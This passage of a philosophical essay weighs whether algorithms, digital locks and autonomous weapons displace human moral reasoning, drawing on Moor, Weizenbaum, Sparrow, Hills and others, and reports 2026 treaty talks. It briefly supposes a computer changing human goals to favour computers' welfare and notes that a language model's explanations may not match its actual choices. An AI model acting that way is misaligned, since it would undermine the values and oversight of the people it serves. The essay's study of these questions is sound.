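The dashboard is a simple case of a micro-directive. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2016) predict that micro-directives will make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would enact a goal, even a complex one, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands covering all possible scenarios. When a citizen faced a legal choice, the machine would send her the command for her situation. She would have the certainty of a rule and the close fit of a standard without having to interpret the law, and no legislature or court would need to act again.

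Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023) gives the takedown notice under America's Digital Millennium Copyright Act as a present-day example. The notice identifies particular material and demands its removal, so a website can comply without asking what copyright is for. The example is limited, however, because the notice comes from someone claiming to act for the copyright owner, whereas Casey and Niblett imagine commands derived from a public goal.

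Suppose a legislature adopts the goal that drivers should always be able to stop within the road they can see to be clear. A driver is passing a school in the rain, with 30 metres of clear road ahead. At a speed of v metres per second, her car covers vt metres during her reaction time t and another v²/(2a) metres while it brakes at a rate a. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the system solves 1.5v + v²/8 = 30 and gets 10.6 metres per second, which her dashboard shows as 38 kilometres an hour. On a dry road, with braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would show 45.

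The figure of 30 metres depends on a moral judgment, even though the calculation looks technical. A row of parked vans begins 15 metres ahead, and a child could step out from between them. If the system has to allow for that child, the safe speed falls to 23. Whether it should allow for her depends on how much delay drivers ought to accept to protect a child who probably isn't there. Whoever turned the goal into a formula settled that question, but the driver sees only the number.

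Respectful attention to others is the most likely of Shiffrin's three benefits to survive here, because the driver still has to watch the road. But she loses some practice in judgment, because if she had been told only to drive safely, she would have had to notice the vans and decide how to respond to them. The loss may be small, since even Shiffrin does not expect thinking about traffic to deepen anyone's character. A landlord would lose more if an algorithm told him the permitted late fee for each tenant, because he would otherwise have to decide how to treat someone over whom he has power.

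Both would also learn less than they would from an ordinary rule. A driver who obeys a posted limit of 30 knows the limit and can ask whether it suits the street. The number on the dashboard is out of date within a minute, and she can learn almost nothing from it about the next street.

The democratic benefit is weakened most. Residents can campaign against a posted limit, and drivers can argue about what "safely" means. They can hardly argue about a number that changes by the minute and might differ between two drivers in the same street, if the system took account of their reaction times. They could still debate the goal, and that debate might even improve, because a legislature that has to state a goal precisely may have to say how much delay a child's safety is worth, whereas "drive safely" lets it avoid the subject. But Casey and Niblett leave machines to translate the goal, and that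 includes choosing between 15 and 30 metres.

Their description of the system also suggests a reply to worries about autonomy. A micro-directive states what compliance requires, but the driver can still disobey it. She also no longer has to guess what a court will later call safe, and in this respect micro-directives are fairer than the vague standards that Shiffrin defends. Gal (2017) gives this reply some support in *Algorithmic Challenges to Autonomous Choice*, concluding that algorithmic assistants leave some reasons for valuing choice unharmed and may even strengthen them, though other reasons are harder to reconcile with such assistants. The reply protects the driver's freedom more than her judgment, because a person may be free to disobey an instruction and still have no occasion to ask whether it is right.

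In *The Death of Law*, Endicott and Yeung (2021) reject the proposal on different grounds. They call the app that would deliver such commands a "legal satnav" and argue that it would replace law with management, because law governs through general rules. They accept that any general rule treats some similar cases differently, since it has to draw a line somewhere, and that every legal system also needs some norms addressed to particular people. Their objection rests partly on a principle of private agency, which requires the state to treat people as capable of deciding and acting for themselves "in certain crucial respects". A government that issued computed commands to each person would treat her as an object to assess or to gratify.

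The scope of this principle depends largely on which respects count as crucial. Choosing between driving at 38 and 45 on a wet road hardly seems crucial to anyone's agency, but deciding how to treat a tenant or an employee might be. Shiffrin's essay offers one way to tell which choices are crucial, although Endicott and Yeung do not rely on it here. A choice would count as crucial if making it involves paying attention to another person's needs or exercises a kind of judgment that people will need again.

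### When the system decides about someone

The tenant who owes 1,400 euros needs a decision, not an instruction, and automating that decision puts the official's deliberation at risk rather than the tenant's. Endicott and Yeung call automated decisions like this adjudicative micro-directives, because they determine a person's rights and duties in a dispute or an application.

Under Endicott and Yeung's principle of public agency, a community must be able to act responsibly, which requires officials who take "demonstrably reasoned action" on its behalf. An official who refuses a waiver under a general rule can give the rule as her reason. If she instead relays a pattern found by machine learning, she can say only that her office requires her to follow the output. Endicott and Yeung conclude that the state would then bear less responsibility for the content of its decisions.

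This argument applies more strongly to a trained predictor than to the housing office's scoring formula. Whoever chose the formula's points can defend them, so someone acted for reasons before the tenant applied. With a predictor, the office could defend its choice of data and target, but perhaps not the particular combination of facts that led to this refusal.

Endicott and Yeung report that supporters of personalised directives also expect savings from fewer disputes, because nobody would have to argue about how a general rule applies to a particular case. This could hurt the tenant, because his argument that repayment would be "unreasonable" may be the only thing that makes an official think about his mother.

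### Making the wrong act impossible

Technology can also enforce a norm without giving instructions. *Assessing Digital Preemption (and the Future of Law Enforcement?)* (2011) describes cars that brake before a collision and Apple's removal of sexually suggestive applications from iPhones in 2010. It predicts that governments will take an interest in designing devices that make it hard or impossible for users to break the law with them.

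Kerr (2010), in *Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue*, examines copy protection, software that stops people from using a film or a book in ways the seller has not approved. Kerr starts from the idea that locks permit as well as exclude, so whoever holds the key can set the terms on which everyone else acts. Physical objects can work the same way, and Kerr discusses a shopping cart that will not leave the shop's property and a golf cart that stops when someone drives it towards the green. A golfer who might have turned back out of consideration for other players now turns back because the motor has cut out.

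Kerr argues that if such locks became universal, they would weaken people's ability and desire to develop practical wisdom, the judgment about particular situations that a person needs to become virtuous. His argument depends on the locks being widespread, backed by the state and free of limits.

In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, the legal scholar Roger Brownsword bases a similar worry on human dignity. He holds that people express their dignity when they freely choose to do the right thing, and he leaves each person to judge what that is. He argues that regulators must protect the conditions people need to survive, plan their lives, and make moral choices. To make those choices, people must be able to develop as moral agents and have opportunities to act as such. Technology that removes the option of doing wrong threatens the opportunity to choose what is right, even when everyone behaves perfectly.

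Removing the wrong option does not always prevent someone from acting for the right reason. A golfer who cares about other players can steer away from the green for their sake, whether or not the cart would have stopped him. But he never finds out whether his concern would have been enough without the cart's restriction, and a golfer who does not yet have that concern has one fewer occasion to develop it. The example therefore weakens the claim about opportunity more than it weakens Brownsword's condition about moral development.

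A single automatic lock may remove little moral deliberation. A seat-belt interlock, for example, prevents a car from starting until the driver has buckled up. Most drivers buckle up to protect themselves, and few have ever needed to deliberate about it. The moral choice is more visible when a driver makes sure her children are wearing their belts. An interlock that covered every seat would remove one occasion for that care, but she would still have to choose her speed, look out for cyclists and decide whether she was too tired to drive.

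There is also a more favourable view of the interlock. FutureLearn's *How can you design moral technology?* reports that the French thinker Bruno Latour called such devices "congealed morality", and that the philosopher Hans Achterhuis thinks people can delegate part of their moral responsibility to them. On this view, the designers have already done the moral thinking and built its result into the car. Relying on their decision is reasonable for seat belts, where the right answer hardly varies, but it would be a mistake in an emergency they had not foreseen, such as when a driver is fleeing a fire with an injured passenger who cannot wear a belt.

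Exceptions are a normal part of copyright law. A film student in Canada wants to copy a short scene in order to criticise it. Canadian law permits some copying without the owner's consent for purposes such as criticism, provided that it meets a standard of fairness. Without a lock, she would have to ask how much of the film she needs and whether her use would harm the people who made it. A lock that blocks all copying stops her from asking these questions and from making a copy that would have been fair. Canada's Bill C-32, which Kerr criticised, would have prohibited people from getting around such locks, and Canada later enacted similar provisions in its Copyright Modernization Act.

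The copyright owner is also a poor choice to design a lock that settles this question, because the owner has a financial interest in the answer. Kerr's and Brownsword's arguments are therefore much more persuasive for copy protection than for seat belts. Brownsword proposes international agencies to monitor how smart machines affect the conditions he describes, and national commissions to help each society agree on terms for using them, but he would not ban the machines for the sake of dignity. His proposal is sensible because the danger would come from thousands of small devices, most of them harmless on their own.

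Physical design can also remove the need for people who enforce a norm to deliberate. *Punitive and Preventive Justice in an Era of Profiling, Smart Prediction* lists spikes and water sprinklers that deter rough sleepers among the technologies that can support or replace legal rules. An officer enforcing a ban on sleeping in doorways has to approach the person lying there, and may decide to leave him alone on a freezing night. Spikes keep him out of the doorway without any officer having to make that decision.

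### Where the comparison with standards fails

Asking the housing official to deliberate is easier to justify than asking the landlord to reflect on his late fee, because the housing office pays her to decide. Her employer may require her to think about the files in front of her, and the tenant has a claim on her attention because judging his hardship is her job. A private citizen's time is her own, and an instruction that spares her a tedious calculation may wrong nobody.

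Shiffrin's contrast between vague and precise directives also leaves out the reasons a system can give for its output. A dashboard could show "38: school closing, wet road, vans hiding the kerb". The driver might then notice the vans and learn to look for them in a street where the system was not working. Shiffrin thinks that people who consult a lawyer about "good faith" often end up discussing what the phrase requires. Unlike a system that showed only a number, one that explained its answer and responded to objections would be closer to that lawyer than to a road sign.

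A precise instruction may also free attention for a harder question. If software adds up the tenant's arrears and checks his employment dates, the official has more time to consider whether he could pay without neglecting his mother. A driver who no longer has to estimate her stopping distance can watch the pavement. Shared Space designers feared that road signs had the opposite effect. Both effects are plausible, and which one occurs probably depends on whether an important question remains and whether the person knows that she must answer it. An official given the completed arrears sheet knows that she still has to judge hardship, but if the sheet is also marked "refuse", she may think that her work is finished.

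### Four predictions about displacement

Because of these differences, uses of algorithms probably vary in how much they displace moral reasoning. When the system decides alone, or a lock leaves the person nothing to decide, there is no need to predict how the person will reason in that case. The effect is uncertain when someone is still supposed to judge. The predictions below are inferred from the arguments above, and an office could test each one by changing one feature of its system and keeping the rest fixed.

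1. **Displacement is likelier when the output is a verdict on the evaluative question.** "Repayment would be reasonable" answers the question that the official is there to consider. "Four months without work, one dependant" leaves it open, although a misleading choice of facts could still push her towards an answer.

2. **Displacement is likelier when the output comes before the person has judged.** An official who has already formed a view has something to compare with the output, and a disagreement may make her think again. If she sees the output first, she may only ask whether it looks acceptable.

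3. **Displacement is likelier when the output comes without contestable reasons.** A score of 0.31 gives the official nothing specific to dispute. If the system states that it treated the tenant as having no dependants, she can find the mother in the file and the tenant can correct the mistake.

4. **Displacement is likelier when the output recurs across most cases.** An official who receives a recommendation in one file out of twenty still judges the other nineteen herself. If a recommendation accompanies every file, she gets much less practice, and may be less able to notice when one of them is wrong.

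## Testing the reasons for keeping a decision with people

An office that finds its officials following an algorithm still has to decide whether that is bad. Some reasons for keeping a decision with people depend on the machine's mistakes, so they will weaken as machines improve. Other reasons concern something that a correct verdict cannot provide. Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, quotes a question from the philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman that helps to tell the two kinds apart. They ask whether there would be "any residual discomfort with the technology" if AI decisions became fairer than typical human ones.

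### Weizenbaum's limit and Moor's reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people ought not to give computers certain tasks even if computers can do them. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, he relied on a distinction between deciding, which is a calculation and so can be programmed, and choosing, which requires judgment and draws partly on emotion. He also complained, in a passage reproduced in *The Limits of Computation*, that computers had strengthened people's existing tendency to see themselves as mechanisms.

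His argument about judges and psychiatrists has two premises. The first is that they deal with human troubles, and only someone who understands such troubles as a human being does can judge them properly. The second is that a computer's intelligence will always be "absolutely alien" to human concerns. He concluded that people should not give computers this work. He accepted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

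Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from far away may treat a village's patients better than anyone who grew up there, and a computer may be very good at choosing treatments for infections even though it never has one. The only way to find out how well a computer decides is to test it on each kind of task. Moor thought that nobody yet knew how well computers would decide in most kinds of task.

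For some tasks, a record of results is enough to show competence. Someone who regularly picks winning horses is good at it, whether or not he can explain how. But a professor's grades are much harder to mark as correct or incorrect, so Moor would also look at the reasons the professor gives for them. His example of a computer that could pass this kind of test was MYCIN, a program with more than 200 rules that recommended drugs for bacterial infections. Experts disagreed about some treatments, but in an early evaluation they found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable. A doctor who doubted a recommendation could ask the program how it had reached it. Moor thought a computer might conceivably justify a legal judgment just as well, perhaps with "a superb philosophical theory of justice".

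MYCIN's explanations were good evidence of how it reached its recommendations because the same rules produced both. A language model's explanation is more generated text, and *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found that it may not match the model's choices. Moor's test is therefore harder to apply to language models than it was to MYCIN. But the difficulty of getting good evidence about how a model decides does not support Weizenbaum's claim that a computer's basis for deciding must always be unacceptable.

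Moor was equally strict with people who trust computers too easily. A company might announce that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when the computer has only listed the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. He argued that "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone has rigorously tested what the computer can do.

But his medical examples make his case easier. A patient with an infection mostly wants the right drug, while a defendant wants the right sentence but may also object to how the court reached it. That seems to be Weizenbaum's point when he complains about "bases". Later philosophers have tried to say more exactly what the defendant would be missing.

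Moor also asked whether people should forbid computers to make some decisions even when they are competent to make them, and he rejected three blanket bans. The first would reserve for people every decision they want to make, but saving patients' lives may matter more than letting people enjoy making medical decisions. The second would reserve every decision that people make better, but it may be right to accept slightly worse decisions to spare people dangerous or numbing work, such as long space flights. The third would forbid computers to make decisions that people cannot override, but Moor imagined roads where computers drive well and accidents rise sharply whenever people take over, and he thought there would be a persuasive case for removing the override.

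Moor did accept that computers should not decide people's basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. People judge a computer's decisions by whether they promote things such as human life, happiness and the search for truth. If a computer changed those goals, for instance by promoting computers' welfare at people's expense, people would have nothing more basic by which to judge the change. This limit would hold however competent computers became, because one verdict is better than another only according to goals that people already have. Moor expected the limit to exclude very little, since people rarely change their basic values.

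Johnson (2025) argues in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that nobody can keep to this limit, because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions. The housing office's threshold supports her, because setting it meant weighing tenants' hardship against the office's income. Moor's exception covers priorities as well as goals, so a strict reading would keep far more decisions from computers than he expected. The exception is more workable if it requires people to set such priorities knowingly and lets the computer apply them.

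### The decision to kill in war

That demand is hardest to meet in war, where philosophers developed several of the later arguments. According to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), countries are already developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention.

Suppose an army holds a town and uses such a weapon to guard the road at night. The weapon classifies anyone who approaches as a fighter or a civilian, and it fires at fighters without needing a person's approval. When soldiers guarded the road, 5 of every 100 people they shot were civilians. The weapon has reduced this to 2 without letting more attackers through. These figures are invented to give the weapon the better record. One night a man walks up the road carrying something long over his shoulder that could be a rifle or a fence post.

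Whether a person is carrying a rifle is a question of fact, but the law of war also requires moral judgment. It forbids an attack on a lawful target if the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. "Excessive" is a standard in the same sense as "unreasonable", and applying it means ranking civilians' lives against a military gain. Even Moor's permissive view therefore seems to rule out a weapon that sets this ranking itself. A commander could fix a ratio in advance, but the weapon would then apply a rule where the law requires a judgment about the particular attack.

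### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, thought that philosophers' arguments against autonomous weapons often lacked substance, and offered two objections of their own. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a procedure that a machine could follow. This would lose its force if machines gave better verdicts than people, since they would then be managing either with such a procedure or without one. The other objection allows that a machine might reach the right verdict:

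1. A person who kills in war ought to do it for the right reasons, such as the threat that the target poses.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons, because it has no beliefs or desires and cannot treat a fact as counting in favour of an act.
3. So there is something wrong with letting a machine kill, even when it picks a lawful target.

To support the opening premise, they describe two soldiers who obey orders and hit only lawful targets. One hates an ethnic group and enlists because a just war gives him a legal way to kill its members. The other is a sociopath who feels nothing about the people he shoots. Many people would still be uneasy about sending either of them to fight. If the results are the same as with other soldiers, the unease must be about the men's reasons, unless it is a disguised worry about results. Real sociopaths are dangerous, and it is hard to imagine one who is certain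 never to misbehave.

Another difficulty is that a guided missile does not act for reasons either, and this does not seem to matter, because the person who fired it acted for reasons. A defender of the weapon on the road could say the same about the army that put it there. But the army's reasons were for guarding the road, and nobody had a reason for killing this man, because nobody knew he was there. He is in the same position as the tenant who was turned down using a predictor, without any official having thought about his mother.

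The argument would therefore hold even if the machine's decisions were better, but it would not always settle the question. Replacing the weapon with soldiers would kill three more civilians for every hundred people shot, and frightened soldiers in the dark do not always fire for good reasons. It is hard to believe that those three people should die so that somebody can shoot for the right reasons. The argument matters more when people and machines decide about equally well.

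It also covers only acts whose moral character depends on why someone does them, such as killing, punishing and forgiving. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hoped that their objections would not also condemn unarmed autonomous technology, but accepted that this might be unavoidable. The moral character of some civilian decisions probably does depend on the reasons behind them. A housing office that refuses a tenant a waiver because of his postcode has treated him badly, even if he did not deserve the waiver. Jenkins and Purves (2016) point out in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that machines will increasingly decide how to distribute benefits and burdens, and that critics often worry that robots will lack capacities such as empathy.

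### What the target is owed

Other philosophers start from the person who dies. Peter Asaro, in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), argues that people have a duty not to hand over the authority to kill, because a human being should make a considered decision before taking a life. Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), adapts an idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even enemies in war should relate to each other as persons. Put together, their reasoning is roughly this:

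1. An enemy is still a person, so respecting him requires someone to recognise this and consider whether he has to die.
2. A machine can classify him, but it cannot recognise him as a person.
3. So an army wrongs him by letting a machine decide to kill him, even if he is a lawful target.

Shiffrin values similar attention between citizens, but here its absence wrongs a particular man. George Orwell described such attention in an essay about fighting in the Spanish Civil War. He had a clear shot at an enemy soldier running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire, partly because a man in that state looked to him like a fellow human being, not a fascist. The soldier was a lawful target, so a weapon that classified him correctly would have shot him.

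However, soldiers rarely get such a close look. An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates may never see the people it kills, and most people do not think this makes every shell a special wrong. Sparrow accepts that conventions partly determine what counts as respect, as they do for the treatment of the dead. If so, people might get used to autonomous weapons as they got used to artillery, and the argument would lose some of its force even if the weapons themselves had not changed.

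*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, makes a related argument about the victim. A person harmed by a moral agent can say that he has been wronged, whereas a computer's decision is different in nature, even if it is no worse. The family of the man on the road could still say that the army wronged him by using the weapon, but no person would have decided that he should die.

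A more accurate machine would not give the man the attention he is owed. But his claim to attention would compete with other people's claims not to be killed by mistake, which are more important. Sometimes an army can satisfy both by requiring the weapon and a soldier to agree before either fires. A civilian would die only if both made the same mistake, so this arrangement would kill no more civilians than the weapon alone, and probably fewer if the soldier judged independently. It would also let more attackers through, because either could prevent a justified shot. And if the soldier merely confirmed what he saw on the screen, the man on the road would still not get any real attention.

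The argument therefore counts against machines that decide to kill, but not against machines that refuse to. Similarly, the tenant has little reason to complain if software cancels his debt without anyone thinking about him, but more reason to want someone to think about him before the office refuses him.

### Being open to the same judgment

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, looked for a defence of human judgment that would outlast machines' mistakes. They expect the usual defence, that people catch errors which machines miss, to wear thin as technology improves. Theirs is about equality between citizens:

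1. In a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves.
2. A machine cannot stand trial or go to prison.
3. So a machine should not judge people, however good its verdicts are.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call this requirement role-reversibility. A juror who could one day be a defendant has a reason to think "there but for the grace of God", and they think this makes the verdict an act of self-rule. They consider it one of the best reasons for keeping jury trials. By the same reasoning, they say the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when robots can be defendants.

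Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023) that role-reversibility is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. One plausible end is to stop a ruling class from imposing penalties that its own members will never face. A machine belongs to no class and has no relatives to protect, so it may not need the threat of being judged to be fair. But the people who commission it might belong to such a class, and they could face the same judgment only if they too were subject to the system.

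Human judges do not always meet the requirement either. A housing official with a secure salary and no rent to pay is unlikely to ask for a hardship waiver, although the policy would apply to her if she did. Role-reversibility may do little to make her think about the tenant's position if it requires only that the policy formally apply to her. Requiring a realistic chance that she will need a waiver would disqualify many of the people who now make these decisions.

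Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) later connected the idea to mercy in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They argue that people show mercy more easily when they are open to the same judgment themselves, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate it, even in principle. The last claim is plausible if mercy means giving up a penalty that the court is entitled to impose. A programmer could write a rule that halves the sentence of anyone with a sick child, but those defendants would then be entitled to the reduction, so it would no longer be mercy.

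A defendant may care less about this distinction than about getting home to his child. Human mercy is also uneven, since a judge may more easily imagine herself in the place of someone who talks like her. The argument does not depend on machines giving worse verdicts, but anyone who accepts it must value mercy enough to tolerate this unfairness.

The role-reversibility argument best fits decisions that citizens make about each other, such as criminal verdicts and, less strongly, hardship waivers. It has little bearing on the man on the road, because he may belong to another country and he and the soldiers are not governing themselves together. A soldier who shot him without justification could face a court martial, but that is a reason for making soldiers answerable, which an army might do without role-reversibility.

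### Taking a moral verdict on trust

Someone who adopts a moral verdict because another person or a machine gave it, without grasping the reasons, is practising moral deference. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes a woman called Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but comes to realise that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong. What she lacks is moral understanding, which would let her explain in her own words why it is wrong and apply the same reasons to a slightly different case. Hills's argument is as follows:

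1. Acting well, and being able to justify oneself to others, requires understanding why an act is right.
2. People do not usually gain this understanding by taking a verdict on trust.
3. So they have strong reason to think a moral question through for themselves, even when a reliable source could answer it.

This concerns only moral verdicts. A soldier can rely on the weapon's sensors to detect that the man is carrying a rifle without losing any moral understanding. But a soldier can also follow an on-screen verdict that killing him would be justified without understanding why it would be.

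David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), objects that refusing to defer can put other people at risk. His example is someone who tends to support his country's wars at first and regrets it later, while a friend's early judgment about them is more reliable. If he relies on his own opinion the next time, he is more likely to support an unjust war than if he defers to his friend. He would understand his decision better, but he would be risking other people's lives to do so.

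Enoch's objection becomes stronger as machines improve. If a commander switched off the weapon because she wanted to understand each decision, and her soldiers then killed more civilians than it would have, her choice would be hard to defend to the families of the additional victims. Hills's argument therefore weakens the most of the five if machines' verdicts become better than people's.

Even so, people could not give up moral understanding altogether, because they need some of it to recognise a reliable adviser. In Enoch's example, the man knows that his friend's judgment is better because he later comes to agree with it after thinking about the wars himself. An army would have no list of correct answers for checking a machine's verdicts on when civilian deaths are excessive, so somebody would have to judge a sample of them. After a generation of deferring to the machine, the army might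 have nobody who could do this well.

Yang is less worried that people will defer to machines. His argument uses Aristotle's view that people are responsible for what they do voluntarily and knowingly. He accepts that an advanced machine might have enough control over its actions to act voluntarily. But he argues that without fear, pity and shame it could not perceive what matters morally, and so could not be responsible. People would then have to stay involved in the decision, which would exercise their own judgment. The argument gives people a reason to stay involved but does not show that they will, because an official can follow a machine's recommendations for years before anyone asks who is responsible for them.

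Hills's argument applies most clearly when a decision mainly affects the person making it, or when she will have to explain it or face similar decisions later. Eleanor can take her time deciding whether to eat meat without much risk to other people, though she may wrong animals in the meantime. The housing official will meet other tenants in trouble, and the tenant she refused may ask her why. Enoch's objection seems more persuasive for a single urgent decision where a mistake would harm a stranger.

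### When nobody is responsible

A responsibility gap is a harm that a system causes and for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. The term comes from Andreas Matthias, who argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn would produce such harms:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she could predict and control it well enough.
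2. When a machine keeps learning while people use it, its makers and operators can lose that control.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody will be responsible for some of the harms it causes.

In an earlier article, *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow applied this reasoning to war. He argued that it would be unfair or meaningless to hold the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine responsible for a sufficiently autonomous weapon's crimes. He also held that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can take responsibility for the deaths. If both claims are right, armies should not use these weapons.

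Moor noted in 1979 that "One cannot sue a computer", but he concluded that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent the computer is and why they should use it. This suggests an answer to Matthias. The owner of a dangerous dog cannot predict whom it will bite, but she is responsible if she lets it off the lead. The commander knows that about 2 of every 100 people the weapon shoots will be civilians, so we can fairly ask her to justify taking that risk. The army could also stop the weapon from learning after its tests, which would make Matthias's second premise harder to apply.

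The remaining gap is narrower. The commander can explain why she used the weapon, but perhaps nobody can explain why it mistook this man's fence post for a rifle. She could promise compensation to his family and accept blame for the policy without being able to answer that question. Naming a soldier as responsible for every shot wouldn't help if he had no real chance to prevent it, because blaming him would also be unfair.

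The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes designing military robots that can interpret human expressions of blame and respond appropriately. It argues on practical grounds that robots will certainly make some mistakes and people need ways to improve them. Blame that corrected the weapon would protect the next person on the road. It would do less for the dead man's family, who want someone to understand what happened to him and accept responsibility for it. A change in the weapon's behaviour would not show that it understood anything.

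Better verdicts would make these gaps rarer but would not close the rest. The argument applies to decisions that can seriously wrong someone and that nobody can explain afterwards. It is much weaker against the housing office's scoring formula, because its designers can defend each refusal.

### Danaher on tragic choices

John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. A tragic choice is one in which every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet. Suppose two patients need the only free ventilator and have equally strong claims to it. Whatever the doctor does, at least one of them dies, and the doctor may feel guilty for years.

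Danaher considers three responses to a tragic choice. People can pretend that it is not tragic, which is dishonest. They can hold someone responsible for it, which may be harsh when that person had no good option. Or they can delegate it. Delegating it to another person mostly passes on the burden, but if a machine makes the choice, perhaps nobody has to bear that burden, so the responsibility gap becomes an advantage.

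This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that every responsibility gap is bad. But if the patients' claims are equal, the hospital could toss a coin, which would spare the doctor just as well and be easier to explain to the families. A machine has an advantage over a coin only if it can find a relevant difference between the patients, and then one option may be better, so people could fairly criticise a choice of the other. Using a machine would be easiest to justify where claims are hard to compare and a long comparison would itself distress everyone involved.

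Whether to shoot the man on the road is not a tragic choice, because he is either a fighter or a civilian, and shooting a civilian would be a mistake. A commander could face a tragic choice if she had to decide whether to bomb a building that sheltered several children and a missile crew about to fire on a town. Delegating the decision would relieve her of guilt, but fear of that guilt might have made her look harder for another way to stop the crew. Armies would also be strongly tempted to call ordinary wrongs tragic. Even when a choice is tragic, someone may be responsible for bringing it about, such as the officials who bought too few ventilators.

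### Where the talks on autonomous weapons stand

States have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain kinds of arms. Geo News reported that 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026, after talks overseen by the Netherlands. In October, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on rules. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

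The convention's members then met in Geneva in November to decide whether to begin negotiating a binding agreement. They decide by consensus, so any state can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a legally binding treaty quickly, but that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposing binding commitments. On 21 November, after negotiating all night, the members agreed on a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

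Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026), although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately. So at the end of November 2026 there was no treaty on autonomous weapons and no mandate committing states to negotiate a binding one.

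The ICRC wants a binding agreement to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. As machines improve, the philosophical arguments support these two bans to different degrees, although this comparison is an inference and not the ICRC's reasoning. Matthias's argument supports banning unpredictable weapons, but a weapon that an army had tested thoroughly might fall outside that ban. The arguments about right reasons and respect support the ban on targeting people directly, and they would still apply to the weapon on the road even though it kills fewer civilians than soldiers do. A state that supported the second ban would have to accept that it might sometimes lead to more deaths, unless soldiers could use the same technology to help them decide when not to fire.

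## Testing the reasons for letting an algorithm decide

Some moral decisions arise when no person is in a position to make them. A self-driving car that comes upon an accident in its lane has to either brake hard, which could injure its passengers, or swerve, which could hit the car alongside. In Conitzer's version of this case, handing control back to the passenger does little good because she has not been following the traffic. Once self-driving cars are on the road, their software has to determine who bears which risk, though people can still object to the cars altogether.

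Conitzer lists seven reasons to expect AI systems to make moral decisions, but he does not argue that the benefits outweigh the harms in his examples. Two of the reasons are speed and volume, since nobody could judge every sensitive advertisement a website might show. If a system decides because there are too many cases, people can still review a sample, and a larger one where each decision matters more. Nobody can step in before the harm if the system decides because there is no time, and Conitzer sees no inherent limit to how bad that harm could be.

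Knowledge and money are also reasons to automate. A medical system might predict the effects of treatments better than doctors can, but to recommend one it has to weigh the patient's pain against her chance of survival. Doctors cannot review its choice properly if it cannot explain that choice in terms they understand, so the risk is higher. Conitzer's example about money is a government health hotline run by software that answers calls less well than trained staff would. The software also has to decide which callers reach one of the few people on duty. The government could spend the savings on preventing illness, but the people who benefited might not be the callers who got worse advice.

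The case for automation is strongest where software would make the decision even if moral considerations were left out of it. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes an exchange with three patients, each with a willing but incompatible donor. One patient has type A blood and a type B donor, while the other two have type B blood and type A donors. The type A patient can swap donors with only one of the others, so one of those two must go without a kidney. A standard program chooses between them, and its choice depends on technical details of how it searches. That search order is not a lottery. A hospital could defend a lottery, but someone would have to choose to use one.

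Waiting for a better system can also lead to deaths. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) point out in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that refusing to allow self-driving cars until they are perfectly safe means losing lives that imperfect but safer cars would have saved in the meantime.

### Inconsistency between judges

Conitzer's remaining reasons are about human weakness. People judge badly when they are tired, drunk or personally involved, and they can be biased or corrupt. Nobody can bribe an algorithm, and an auditor can test it on thousands of invented cases, which would be impractical with a human judge. Conitzer accepts that algorithms can be unfairly biased too, and that much more work is needed before they deliver this advantage.

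Judges can also be inconsistent, which is harder to notice because each decision may look sensible by itself. Suppose two judges each decide which of the same six defendants should wait for trial in jail. By law, they must consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court. The risks below are invented, and neither judge can see them.

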